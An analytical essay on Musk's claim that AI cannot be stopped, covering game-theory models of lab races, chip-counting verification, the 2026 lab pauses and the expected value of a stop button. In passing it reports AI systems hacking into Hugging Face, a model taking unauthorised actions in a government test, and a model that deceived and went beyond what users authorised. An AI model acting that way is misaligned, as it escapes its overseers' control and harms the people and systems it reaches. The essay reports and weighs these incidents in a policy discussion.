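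Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, is much less forgiving of this kind of reasoning. Rhodes (2026), *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes people passing responsibility around in a circle. AI companies say only the government can slow them, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say the race with China prevents them from stopping. Rhodes calls it a myth that people can do nothing.

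Musk fits only part of that description. He says he can't stop, but he doesn't rely on fear of China to justify it. The Economist found him much less worried about Chinese labs than other AI bosses, such as Amodei, are. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models.

### Bad timing

The BBC and several other outlets reported Musk's words alongside OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The BBC report in Oslobođenje gave the correct dates but did not point out the contrast between the two.

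The News International went further, calling the timing "unfortunate". It described a widening gap between Musk's philosophical acceptance of AI and real incidents, and said the disclosure undermined him. The Economist's editors were also uneasy, but for broader reasons. They introduced the audio version of an article about the interview, *Elon Musk’s vision for AI*, by saying that his opinions "lead us to some troubling conclusions".

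The point about timing is a weak criticism of what Musk knew, because he spoke before OpenAI's admission. The break-in is also the kind of event his proposed calls between labs were meant to address, so it supports his worries at least as much as it undercuts his optimism.

Musk's later behaviour is better evidence of whether he was complacent, and it is mixed. He endorsed Amodei's essay, which gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, and a thoroughly complacent man would probably not have done that. But his three-word post doesn't show that the attack persuaded him, and within weeks he was promising abundance again.

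### Words that cost nothing

The harshest reading concerns the endorsement. Aldo Grech, who writes about political manipulation, published *Dario Is Right* (2026) on 17 September, five days after Musk's post. He argues that Musk supports caution only while he risks nothing by it. Trump had called the idea behind Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy", and neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. Grech calls their silence cowardice and says he doesn't need to know the motive, because they were silent whether they acted from fear, ambition or a sincere belief that staying close to power works better than confronting it.

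Three days of silence after Trump's post was weak evidence for Grech's argument. The argument became stronger over the following weeks, because Musk went to Trump's White House lunch and there was no public sign that he had defended the slowdown in between.

Grech's account of 2023 is less convincing. He says Musk and Altman have failed the same test twice, by calling AI dangerous and then going quiet when the person with power over their companies disagreed. Musk did sign the pause letter and then build a competing lab, which looks bad. But no president publicly rejected the letter as Trump rejected Amodei's essay, so 2023 doesn't show Musk giving way to political pressure.

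The best counterexample to the claim that Musk supports safety only when he has nothing to lose is his support in 2024 for SB 1047, the California bill that would probably have bound xAI. He risked less than it may seem, since he only needed to write one post, but if the claim were true he would have kept quiet.

Grech contrasts Musk with Amodei, whose company has suffered for its principles. In February, Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Trump banned it from federal systems. This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses. It doesn't show what Musk would have lost by defending a slowdown, because the dispute was about weapons and surveillance and began seven months before the essay.

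Grech also treats Musk and Altman too much alike. Altman wrote that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. Musk's endorsement was easier to give because it included no promises.

Even if Musk can't stop anyone else's AI, he can make his own lab careful, and his record on this is poor. In February 2026 Mowshowitz reviewed reports that the few people who had worked on safety at xAI had all left. A former employee told The Verge anonymously that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there and that he did not want a "fake department" to reassure outsiders. He cited Tesla and SpaceX as companies with good safety records and no safety team, but Mowshowitz points out that both have staff who specialise in safety. The former employees may have had grievances,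 but FLI's failing grade in July is consistent with their account. This evidence supports Grech better than anything in his own essay.

### Had he said it all before?

Gizmodo observed that Musk had already said much of what he told The Economist, referring to his predictions about abundance. It was right about those. Lichtenberg found that Musk had said months earlier, on the podcast People by WTF, that "money disappears as a concept" once AI and robots can meet everyone's needs.

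Other outlets saw a change. GMX described Musk's stance as a "philosophical pivot" after years of fear. Business Today (2026), a Sri Lankan magazine, said his thinking had moved from particular technologies to a transformation of the whole economy. The magazine's claim is doubtful, because he was already telling the British prime minister about a future without scarcity in 2023.

None of these outlets separated Musk's comments about being unable to stop AI from those about whether anyone should. The continuity reading is right about the first, because he had been saying since at least July 2023 that he couldn't stop or even slow AI. His tone wasn't new either, as Hetzner's report on Grok 4's launch shows.

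GMX is closer to the truth on the second, because Musk's remark that perhaps people should leave a stop button alone seems new. The claim that nothing changed conflicts with his answer on the Katie Miller Podcast seven months earlier, when he still wanted AI to slow down.

The politics of AI had also changed since 2023, and perhaps Musk's view changed with them. The February 2026 article *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* uses his call for a pause to show how far the debate had shifted from safety to growth. Its author had joined a Canadian government task force on AI strategy and was one of only four of its thirty members who focused on safety.

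Some evidence supports the explanation that Musk was following the industry's mood. In September, he agreed within hours when the heads of rival labs began asking for a slower pace, and he talked about the benefits when he was beside a president who wanted speed. But the debate had already turned towards growth by December 2025, when Musk still wished AI would slow down, so if he was following the mood, he did so rather late.

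### The specialists

AI safety researchers and campaigners seem to have written little about the July interview. Mowshowitz's commentary on the February podcast is the fullest specialist discussion of Musk's attitude, but it came five months before the stop-button remark. In the reply quoted there, Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also said that people could make an international ban more likely by, for example, calling their elected representatives and publishing articles. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, criticized talk of inevitability as defeatist in 2023, but he was not talking about Musk.

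Mowshowitz thinks Musk approaches the danger "in ways that let him justify his actions" and sleep at night. He puts some of the blame on Musk's surroundings, especially the huge number of followers on X who support whatever he does. He also credits Musk with admitting that people won't control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, but asks why he still plans to build one.

Mowshowitz's explanation differs from The Economist's charge of self-interest. Musk may know he is exaggerating if he is protecting his share price, but he has to believe what he tells himself if he needs it to sleep. Mowshowitz's explanation fits much of what Musk has said. In December, just after telling Miller about his AI nightmares, Musk said that when he found an irrational fear, "I squelch it." In March he said he had decided to be optimistic, which people don't usually have to do when the evidence has already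 persuaded them.

This reading is still a guess about Musk's thinking, and Mowshowitz is not a neutral observer. Musk had replied to him angrily on X that month, and many of Musk's supporters had joined in.

### Musk's defenders

The Italian newspaper Il Foglio published the most thorough defence, *Elon Musk's version* (2026), which it produced with an AI tool and a long prompt from its editor. The newspaper distinguishes Musk the political campaigner, whom it dislikes, from Musk the entrepreneur, who has repeatedly built things that others thought impossible. It argues that the dates he gives matter less than the direction he predicts, because he often does what he promised, but later than he said he would.

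Il Foglio reports the stop-button remark accurately, including its "perhaps", and then stresses that Musk does not want to go ahead blindly, citing as proof his plan for rival labs to test each other's models. Fortune also led its report of the interview with the testing plan. It presented Musk as asking for more safety checks, whereas Advanced Television presented him as seeing no point in trying to slow AI down.

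The defence is partly fair, since Musk asked for action and many of the headlines left that out. In its account of the Isaacson conversation, 钛媒体 also thought his fear of AI was sincere, and his warnings from before he owned any AI company support that. But testing models before release doesn't explain why he no longer said he would slow AI down. Il Foglio itself found his ideas about institutions much weaker than his ideas about production, a criticism close to Khosla's.

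### Telling the readings apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Musk's public remarks so far are not enough to distinguish clearly between them, though some kinds of evidence would help.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | His view of a slowdown changes whenever its likely effect on xAI and SpaceX changes |
| Trapped competitor | He backs a binding limit on every lab, even one that keeps xAI behind |
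| Complacency | Further serious incidents leave his position and xAI's practices unchanged |
| Cheap talk | He supports limits until someone powerful objects, then drops the subject |
| Self-justification | Private messages show the same optimism when he has no audience to persuade |
| Continuity | An old recording turns up in which he says he would leave a stop button alone |

Musk's private messages could realistically become public, since his lawsuit against OpenAI has already released some of his emails. The speed limits that Amodei wants in American law offer a quicker test. If Musk campaigned for them over Trump's objections and accepted them for xAI, it would be hard to keep saying that his support involves little sacrifice, and even harder to explain it by his share price.

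## Is it true that AI progress cannot be stopped?

Musk is right that he cannot stop AI himself, and probably right that no single lab or country can. He gave The Economist no good reason to think the United States and China could not stop it together. The broadest version of his claim, that nobody can even slow AI down, looks wrong because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026.

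### Four claims in one

Musk's statement, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," is true, but it is only about him. If he closed xAI, its rivals would probably hire its engineers.

The argument that no lab or country could stop AI alone is based on competition. A lab that halts loses customers and staff to labs that carry on, and Kimi K3 had shown that Chinese companies were close behind the American ones. In the full interview with The Economist, Musk said that the Chinese companies had come this close with relatively few chips and would have a good chance of leading if they had more. He said the US government could forbid American companies to use Chinese models but had no authority over the rest of the world. Chinese labs could still continue if the United States stopped its own, though AI progress would probably slow a good deal, because the American labs were ahead and some Chinese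 companies were distilling their models.

It is harder to argue that no group of labs or countries could stop AI. The best argument is that rivals who distrust each other would have to keep an agreement that each could gain by breaking, and that more parties could break it as AI gets cheaper to build. Musk didn't make this argument. He seems to have said that really only the American and Chinese governments "have the power to take action here", though the transcript doesn't identify the speakers. The remark was about limiting the release of a dangerous model, which is much less than stopping AI. Still, a government that can keep a finished model off the market could presumably also forbid a company to train the next one.

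Musk's remark that "all roads lead to acceleration" comes closest to saying that nobody can even slow AI. The best argument for this is that AI now does much of the work of building AI, so each advance speeds up the next. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. But ordinary obstacles slow AI all the time. Musk said the main obstacle outside China was electricity, along with cooling. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) describes American communities trying to block new data centres over farmland, water and power bills. Companies can build elsewhere, but these residents are already making it harder to build one of the things AI companies most need.

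### What founding OpenAI shows

Musk's only evidence that AI always speeds up was that he had sped it up himself by helping to found OpenAI.

This story counts against the idea that the speed of AI progress is fixed. If founding OpenAI made AI advance faster, then a different choice in 2015 would have slowed it. Another lab might have done the same work at about the same time, but in that case Musk didn't accelerate AI.

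Musk could instead say that people can change when superintelligence arrives but not whether it does. That view is coherent, and he may well hold it. But it implies that pacing is possible, since pacing only changes the date.

The example does show that building a rival is a poor way to slow a race, because the rival must also race to have any influence.

### A race between two labs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A small example with invented numbers makes the problem clearer.

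Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below show how well each lab does, counting both profit and safety, with Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get if both paced. This is the best argument for Musk's pessimism, because both labs may race even if they sincerely prefer a world in which everyone paces.

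The outcome depends heavily on the 3 points a lab gets for racing alone, however. A fine of 2 points for breaking an agreement would reduce this to 1. The risk of an accident would do the same if racing alone gave a lab equal chances of ending up with 3 points or, after an accident, −1, which average to 1. A real accident could also hurt the other lab, but the example leaves that out for simplicity.

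| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Lab A races** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now pace if B paces, since 2 is more than 1, but still race if B races, since 1 is more than 0. Mutual pacing has become stable, meaning that neither lab gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing is stable too. The labs could end up in either, depending on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing gives A an average of 2*p* and racing gives it 1 for certain, so A should pace only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pace.

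Verification, meaning reliable ways for each lab to check what the other is doing, would help by giving A grounds for that confidence. With the original payoffs, it would not be enough by itself, because a lab that was certain its rival was pacing would still gain by racing. But verification would make a fine possible, because labs could then detect a breach.

Verification also matters if the labs face the same choice repeatedly, because quick detection makes an agreement easier to keep. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and each lab paces until the other breaks the agreement, then races in every later round. A lab that cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. If *d* is the probability that another round follows, pacing is worth 2/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so pacing is at least as good when *d* is one half or more.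 If the other lab takes two rounds to notice, the cheating lab gets 3 twice, and *d* must be at least about 0.71. But if both labs expect the next round to be the last, perhaps because whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything, no amount of checking will sustain the agreement.

AI development is harder to slow down when more labs are involved. If a lab has five rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of slowing down with it, the chance that all five will is only about 33%. A slowdown would therefore be easier to achieve if few parties were able to race.

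### Counting the chips

Very few companies can supply what a frontier lab needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Labs install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres that are easy to see in satellite images.

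The United States has used this bottleneck since October 2022 to restrict China's supply of advanced AI chips. Musk told The Economist that a shortage of chips was holding Chinese companies back, since China had plenty of electricity. If he is right, the American government has already slowed AI progress in China, though Kimi K3 still came close to the American models. He also thought China was closer than most people realise to making advanced chips by itself, which would weaken the bottleneck.

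Researchers have suggested using chips to verify limits on the computing used to train AI. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers should keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors could confirm that a lab had stayed under an agreed limit while learning little about how its model worked.

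*Coordinated Pausing*, another proposal from 2023, would have labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model of any size failed, its developer would pause and tell the other labs, which would pause similar work until they could continue safely. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

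Verification by counting chips has serious gaps. Algorithms improve, so a computing limit that was strict when governments agreed to it would allow stronger models a few years later. Governments would also struggle to find all the chips that companies have already sold. Limits on training would miss much of what the labs now fear most, AI doing AI research, because a lab can do that with models it has already trained. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. These gaps are reasons to start early and expect imperfect results, but they don't show that verification is impossible.

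### Technologies that people have restrained

People have stopped or restrained other technologies. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and dozens of countries later banned cloning to produce a child. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. The 2023 pause letter cited human cloning as a precedent, but it is a rather weak one for AI, because few people stood to make money from cloning humans and no army wanted to do it.

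Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because governments did want them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons took effect in 1975. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly built an enormous programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Most countries seem to have complied, so the ban did a lot of good, but it also shows that a country can cheat on a large scale when nobody checks.

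Nuclear arms control is a better model for verification. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts want a similar deal on AI. Although they were still rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty and let each other's inspectors confirm it. AI models are harder to count than missiles because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Large stocks of AI chips are easier to count than models.

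Safety rules also do not necessarily make a country lose a contest with another great power. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) points out that the United States won the Cold War while keeping fairly strict rules on making and transporting nuclear material. He adds that China already regulates some uses of AI more strictly than the United States does, such as the labelling of AI-generated content.

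These cases are good evidence against the general belief that nobody can stop a technology once it becomes possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because none of them involved a product with so many users or so much investment. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

### The labs' employees ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, five days after The Economist published Musk's interview, employees of the leading labs released a short petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures that day in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a software developer, later recorded 1,324.

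The signatories warned that AI research was close to becoming automated and might then move too fast for people to understand or control. They agreed with Musk about labs acting alone, writing that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They also said the world still lacked the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

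The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of those he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. The petition is therefore a much smaller request than the 2023 letter, which probably explains why so many senior people signed it. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies.

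The signatories were still a small minority of the labs' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that they made up about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These are rough figures based on LinkedIn headcounts. He also noticed that one frontier lab, Musk's, was conspicuously missing.

Some critics thought the petition asked for too much. The economist Christian Catalini wondered why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, addressed a similar worry when he signed the petition. He thought a deal between the United States and China would be enough to start with, and would bring in the countries that follow their lead. Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Semafor reported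 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published his own case against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions, although his chief scientist had signed the petition.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories asked for too little. He accused them of playing down the chance that AI would destroy civilisation, and doubted that better security or oversight would contain a machine that could improve itself. If he is right, slowing AI a little would not be enough.

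The petition is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI think it is worth trying to create a way to slow or stop its development. They know far more than most people about what inspectors would have to look for, but they have no special insight into whether the US and Chinese governments would agree to such a system. Getting that agreement is probably the harder part.

### The halts of 2026

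OpenAI slowed down that summer without waiting for an agreement. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then allowed each kind of work to resume once it was secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes two further steps:

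- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

The company said securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The company had also found signs that Astra, an upcoming model family, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks.

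Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious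 safeguards in place.

The pauses were too short to change the race much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after describing its slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and confirms that it had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first and said it surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI had slowed down and apparently still caught up, so a short pause evidently sets a lab back much less than the example above assumes.

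Some people at OpenAI wanted to go further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards.

Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI's progress by weeks.

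These cases are strong evidence that a lab can slow itself down for a while, but weak evidence that the labs could do it together or for long. OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly fixing faults they had found in their own systems, and they had good commercial reasons to do so because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. To show that pacing works, someone would need to find a lab that held back for longer while a rival pulled ahead.

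The US government had more power to delay releases. Nolan reports that officials froze Anthropic's best models in June, and also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These orders limited who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training them.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He did not list a slower pace of AI development, but countries that had agreed to disclose risks and accept independent checks would find it easier to verify a slowdown later.

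### Why the labs have not agreed to slow down

Politics is the largest obstacle. In the terms of the two-lab example, Trump rejected a slowdown because he believes the reward for racing alone is very high. His opposition makes an agreement unlikely while he is president, unless he changes his mind, but it does not show that an agreement would fail under a president who wanted one.

David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, replied that the labs were already free to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He opposed both suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had said much the same of the petition's signatories: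 "They could just stop."

Sacks and Sinofsky are right that nobody forces these companies to build superintelligence. Any of them could do more alone than it has done, as OpenAI's pause showed. But Sacks's advice to agree with each other was legally risky. About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

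Two months after Musk said he could not stop AI, his company SpaceXAI was a defendant in a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow it. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that a slowdown might harm the companies' paying customers. The suit may well fail, since publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing with competitors to slow down.

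The labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By contrast, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a pacing framework immediately in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September.

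Sacks's position is also in tension with his earlier argument against a federal AI regulator. In August he had said that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". A voluntary slowdown by American labs would create the same handicap, so either he thought the risk from China was acceptable or he did not expect the labs to take his advice.

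Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. The European Union is due to apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims there will not have to prove the maker was careless. Liability could make it less profitable to race with an unsafe model, like the fine in the two-lab example. It works best for harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for. It would do much less to deter a catastrophe that bankrupted the lab or left nobody to sue.

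The most important form of Musk's claim, that the United States and China could not stop AI together, remains unproved because they have not seriously tried. If they agreed on limits with inspections, his claim would look much stronger if the limits soon collapsed and mistaken if they held for a few years. OpenAI, at least, has committed itself to more than Musk has. In a statement of its policy aims, it promised to work on industry standards with or without government support, and to press for international ways of deciding when development "should slow or stop".

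### Does saying it make it so?

Tegmark objected in 2023 that calling AI unstoppable helps to make it true. This could happen in the second version of the two-lab example, where each lab paces only if it thinks its rival probably will. A lab that came to believe everyone would race would race too, and so confirm the belief. Musk's words also carry more weight than a commentator's because he controls xAI, and other labs may take them as a sign of what it will do.

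His defenders could reply that he is only describing the situation. In the first version of the example, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so nothing anyone says about the future changes its choice. False hope could also do harm, if people spent years on a treaty that never came and neglected work on making AI safer. Musk's interview also doesn't seem to have discouraged many people at the other labs, since more than a thousand of them had signed the petition within a week of its release.

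The reply holds only while racing is always the better choice. Fines, liability and inspections could change that, but governments and companies would have to create them first, and few people will work for years on measures they are convinced will fail. Musk's pessimism could therefore do real damage even if he is describing today's race correctly.

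## If there were a stop button, should it be left alone?

This section assumes that a working stop button exists, whatever the chances of anyone building one. Musk's reason for perhaps leaving it alone was that abundance is the most likely outcome. But a driver who has had four drinks will most likely get home safely, and whether he should drive also depends on how bad a crash would be and whether he could take the bus. Musk didn't say how much better than ordinary life abundance would have to be to justify a chance of extinction, or whether people could get it more safely by waiting.

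### The rocket and the heat death

Minton Beddoes tried to make Musk weigh the less likely outcome by returning to his old estimate of 10 to 20%. In the full interview with The Economist, Musk replied that "in the long run, we're all dead" and described the heat death of the universe, in which physicists expect it to cool gradually into a thin grey soup. He said that if everything ends like that, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible."

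This is a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction. The heat death is unimaginably far away, and she was asking about the next ten years. The argument would also excuse almost anything, including the nuclear war that Musk named as a threat to abundance. If the journey is what matters, extinction in 2036 would cut it short. Musk doesn't reason this way about Mars, which he wants to settle partly so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. The line about the long run comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used it to criticize economists for ignoring immediate problems.

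She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, "but let's say you can't do anything about it." *Elon Musk on AI* has "but you can't do anything about it". Both versions have the same problem, because a stop button would let people do something about it.

We would learn little about AI even from a plain yes. Two of NASA's 135 space shuttle flights killed their crews, a rate of about 1.5%, so Musk was accepting odds roughly seven to thirteen times worse. Some people would accept those odds for a trip they badly wanted, and that is their choice. But if the rocket exploded, everyone outside it would survive. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk and leave no survivors.

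The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar point with a taxi. You are in the back with two members of your family when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström notes that with AI nobody knows the real odds, the stakes are far larger, and the people in charge haven't asked those they are putting at risk. He thinks all three differences call for more restraint. He seems right about the unknown odds and the lack of consent, but larger stakes are less clearly a reason for restraint, because AI could also do far more good than saving someone five minutes.

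### How good would abundance have to be?

Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future without advanced AI is worth 1, and abundance is worth *V*. If *p* is the chance that building advanced AI causes extinction rather than abundance, building it is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average. That is better than stopping for ever if *V* is more than 1/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of extinction | How much abundance must be worth |
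|---|---|
| 10% | more than 1.11 |
| 20% | more than 1.25 |
| 50% | more than 2 |
| 90% | more than 10 |

On these numbers, Musk's conclusion is fairly easy to defend. Even at a 20% risk, abundance only has to be a quarter better than life without advanced AI, and the future he describes sounds much better than that. But the scale is crude. It leaves out futures in which people survive under an AI that treats them badly, and it counts a sure thing as no better than a gamble with the same average.

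Now suppose people can release the button, so pressing it only delays AI. Say the delay cuts the risk from 20% to 10% because researchers use the time to make AI safer, but loses a share *d* of the value of abundance, *V*. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − *d*)*V*, and going ahead is worth 0.8*V*. Waiting is better if *d* is less than 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

*V* cancels out of the comparison because abundance would be equally valuable with or without a pause. Musk's reason for not pressing the button is therefore an argument against stopping for ever, but not against a pause.

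The largest loss from waiting is probably the people who die before AI can help them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would have saved all of them from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose about 0.75% of the benefit to people now living. A one-year pause would then be worth it if it cut the risk from 20% to just below 19.4%. A delay that halved the risk would be worth it even if it lasted more than ten years, because halving the risk would make up for losing 11% of the benefit.

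If AI brought wealth but didn't lengthen lives, waiting would leave people less time to enjoy it. Someone with 40 years left could then lose up to 2.5% of the benefit for each year of delay, so 11% would cover a delay of a little over four years. That is still much longer than the six-month pause Musk asked for in 2023.

### What is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction faster growth can justify. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending the world, and people choose how long to run it. Jones tries risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up".

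To compare lost lives with extra income, Jones values a year of life at about six years' consumption. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. At a 1% risk, another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption and a loss equivalent to 6%, so people should go ahead. At a 2% risk the loss rises to 12%, and they should stop at once.

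As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more and extra wealth less. If the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should stop it once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption to them. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they are. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4% chance of extinction.

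Jones's second model is closer to Musk's choice. People face the whole risk at once, when they decide whether to adopt AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year with a death rate of 1%. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In one version, AI immediately delivers infinite consumption, which is about as close as an economic model can get to Musk's "quasi-infinite economy".

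| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth alone doesn't justify a 10% risk, let alone 20%. A limit of 7.1% means infinite wealth makes *V* only about 1.08, just short of the 1.11 needed to justify a 10% risk. If γ is 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing. He notes that much economic research uses values above 1.

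Musk's idea of abundance, more goods and services than people can use, also suggests that wellbeing has a ceiling. Goods that nobody can use don't make anyone better off, so much of the wealth he predicts would add nothing to the case for taking the risk. More wealth would still matter enormously to people who are poor now, but they need far less than a quasi-infinite economy would produce.

Better health makes much more difference than extra money. When Jones assumes AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to between 27 and 30% even with γ at 2 or 3. Longer lives and extinction both affect how long people live, so the gain doesn't shrink as the value of extra money does. Musk would have a stronger argument if he talked less about goods and services and more about curing diseases.

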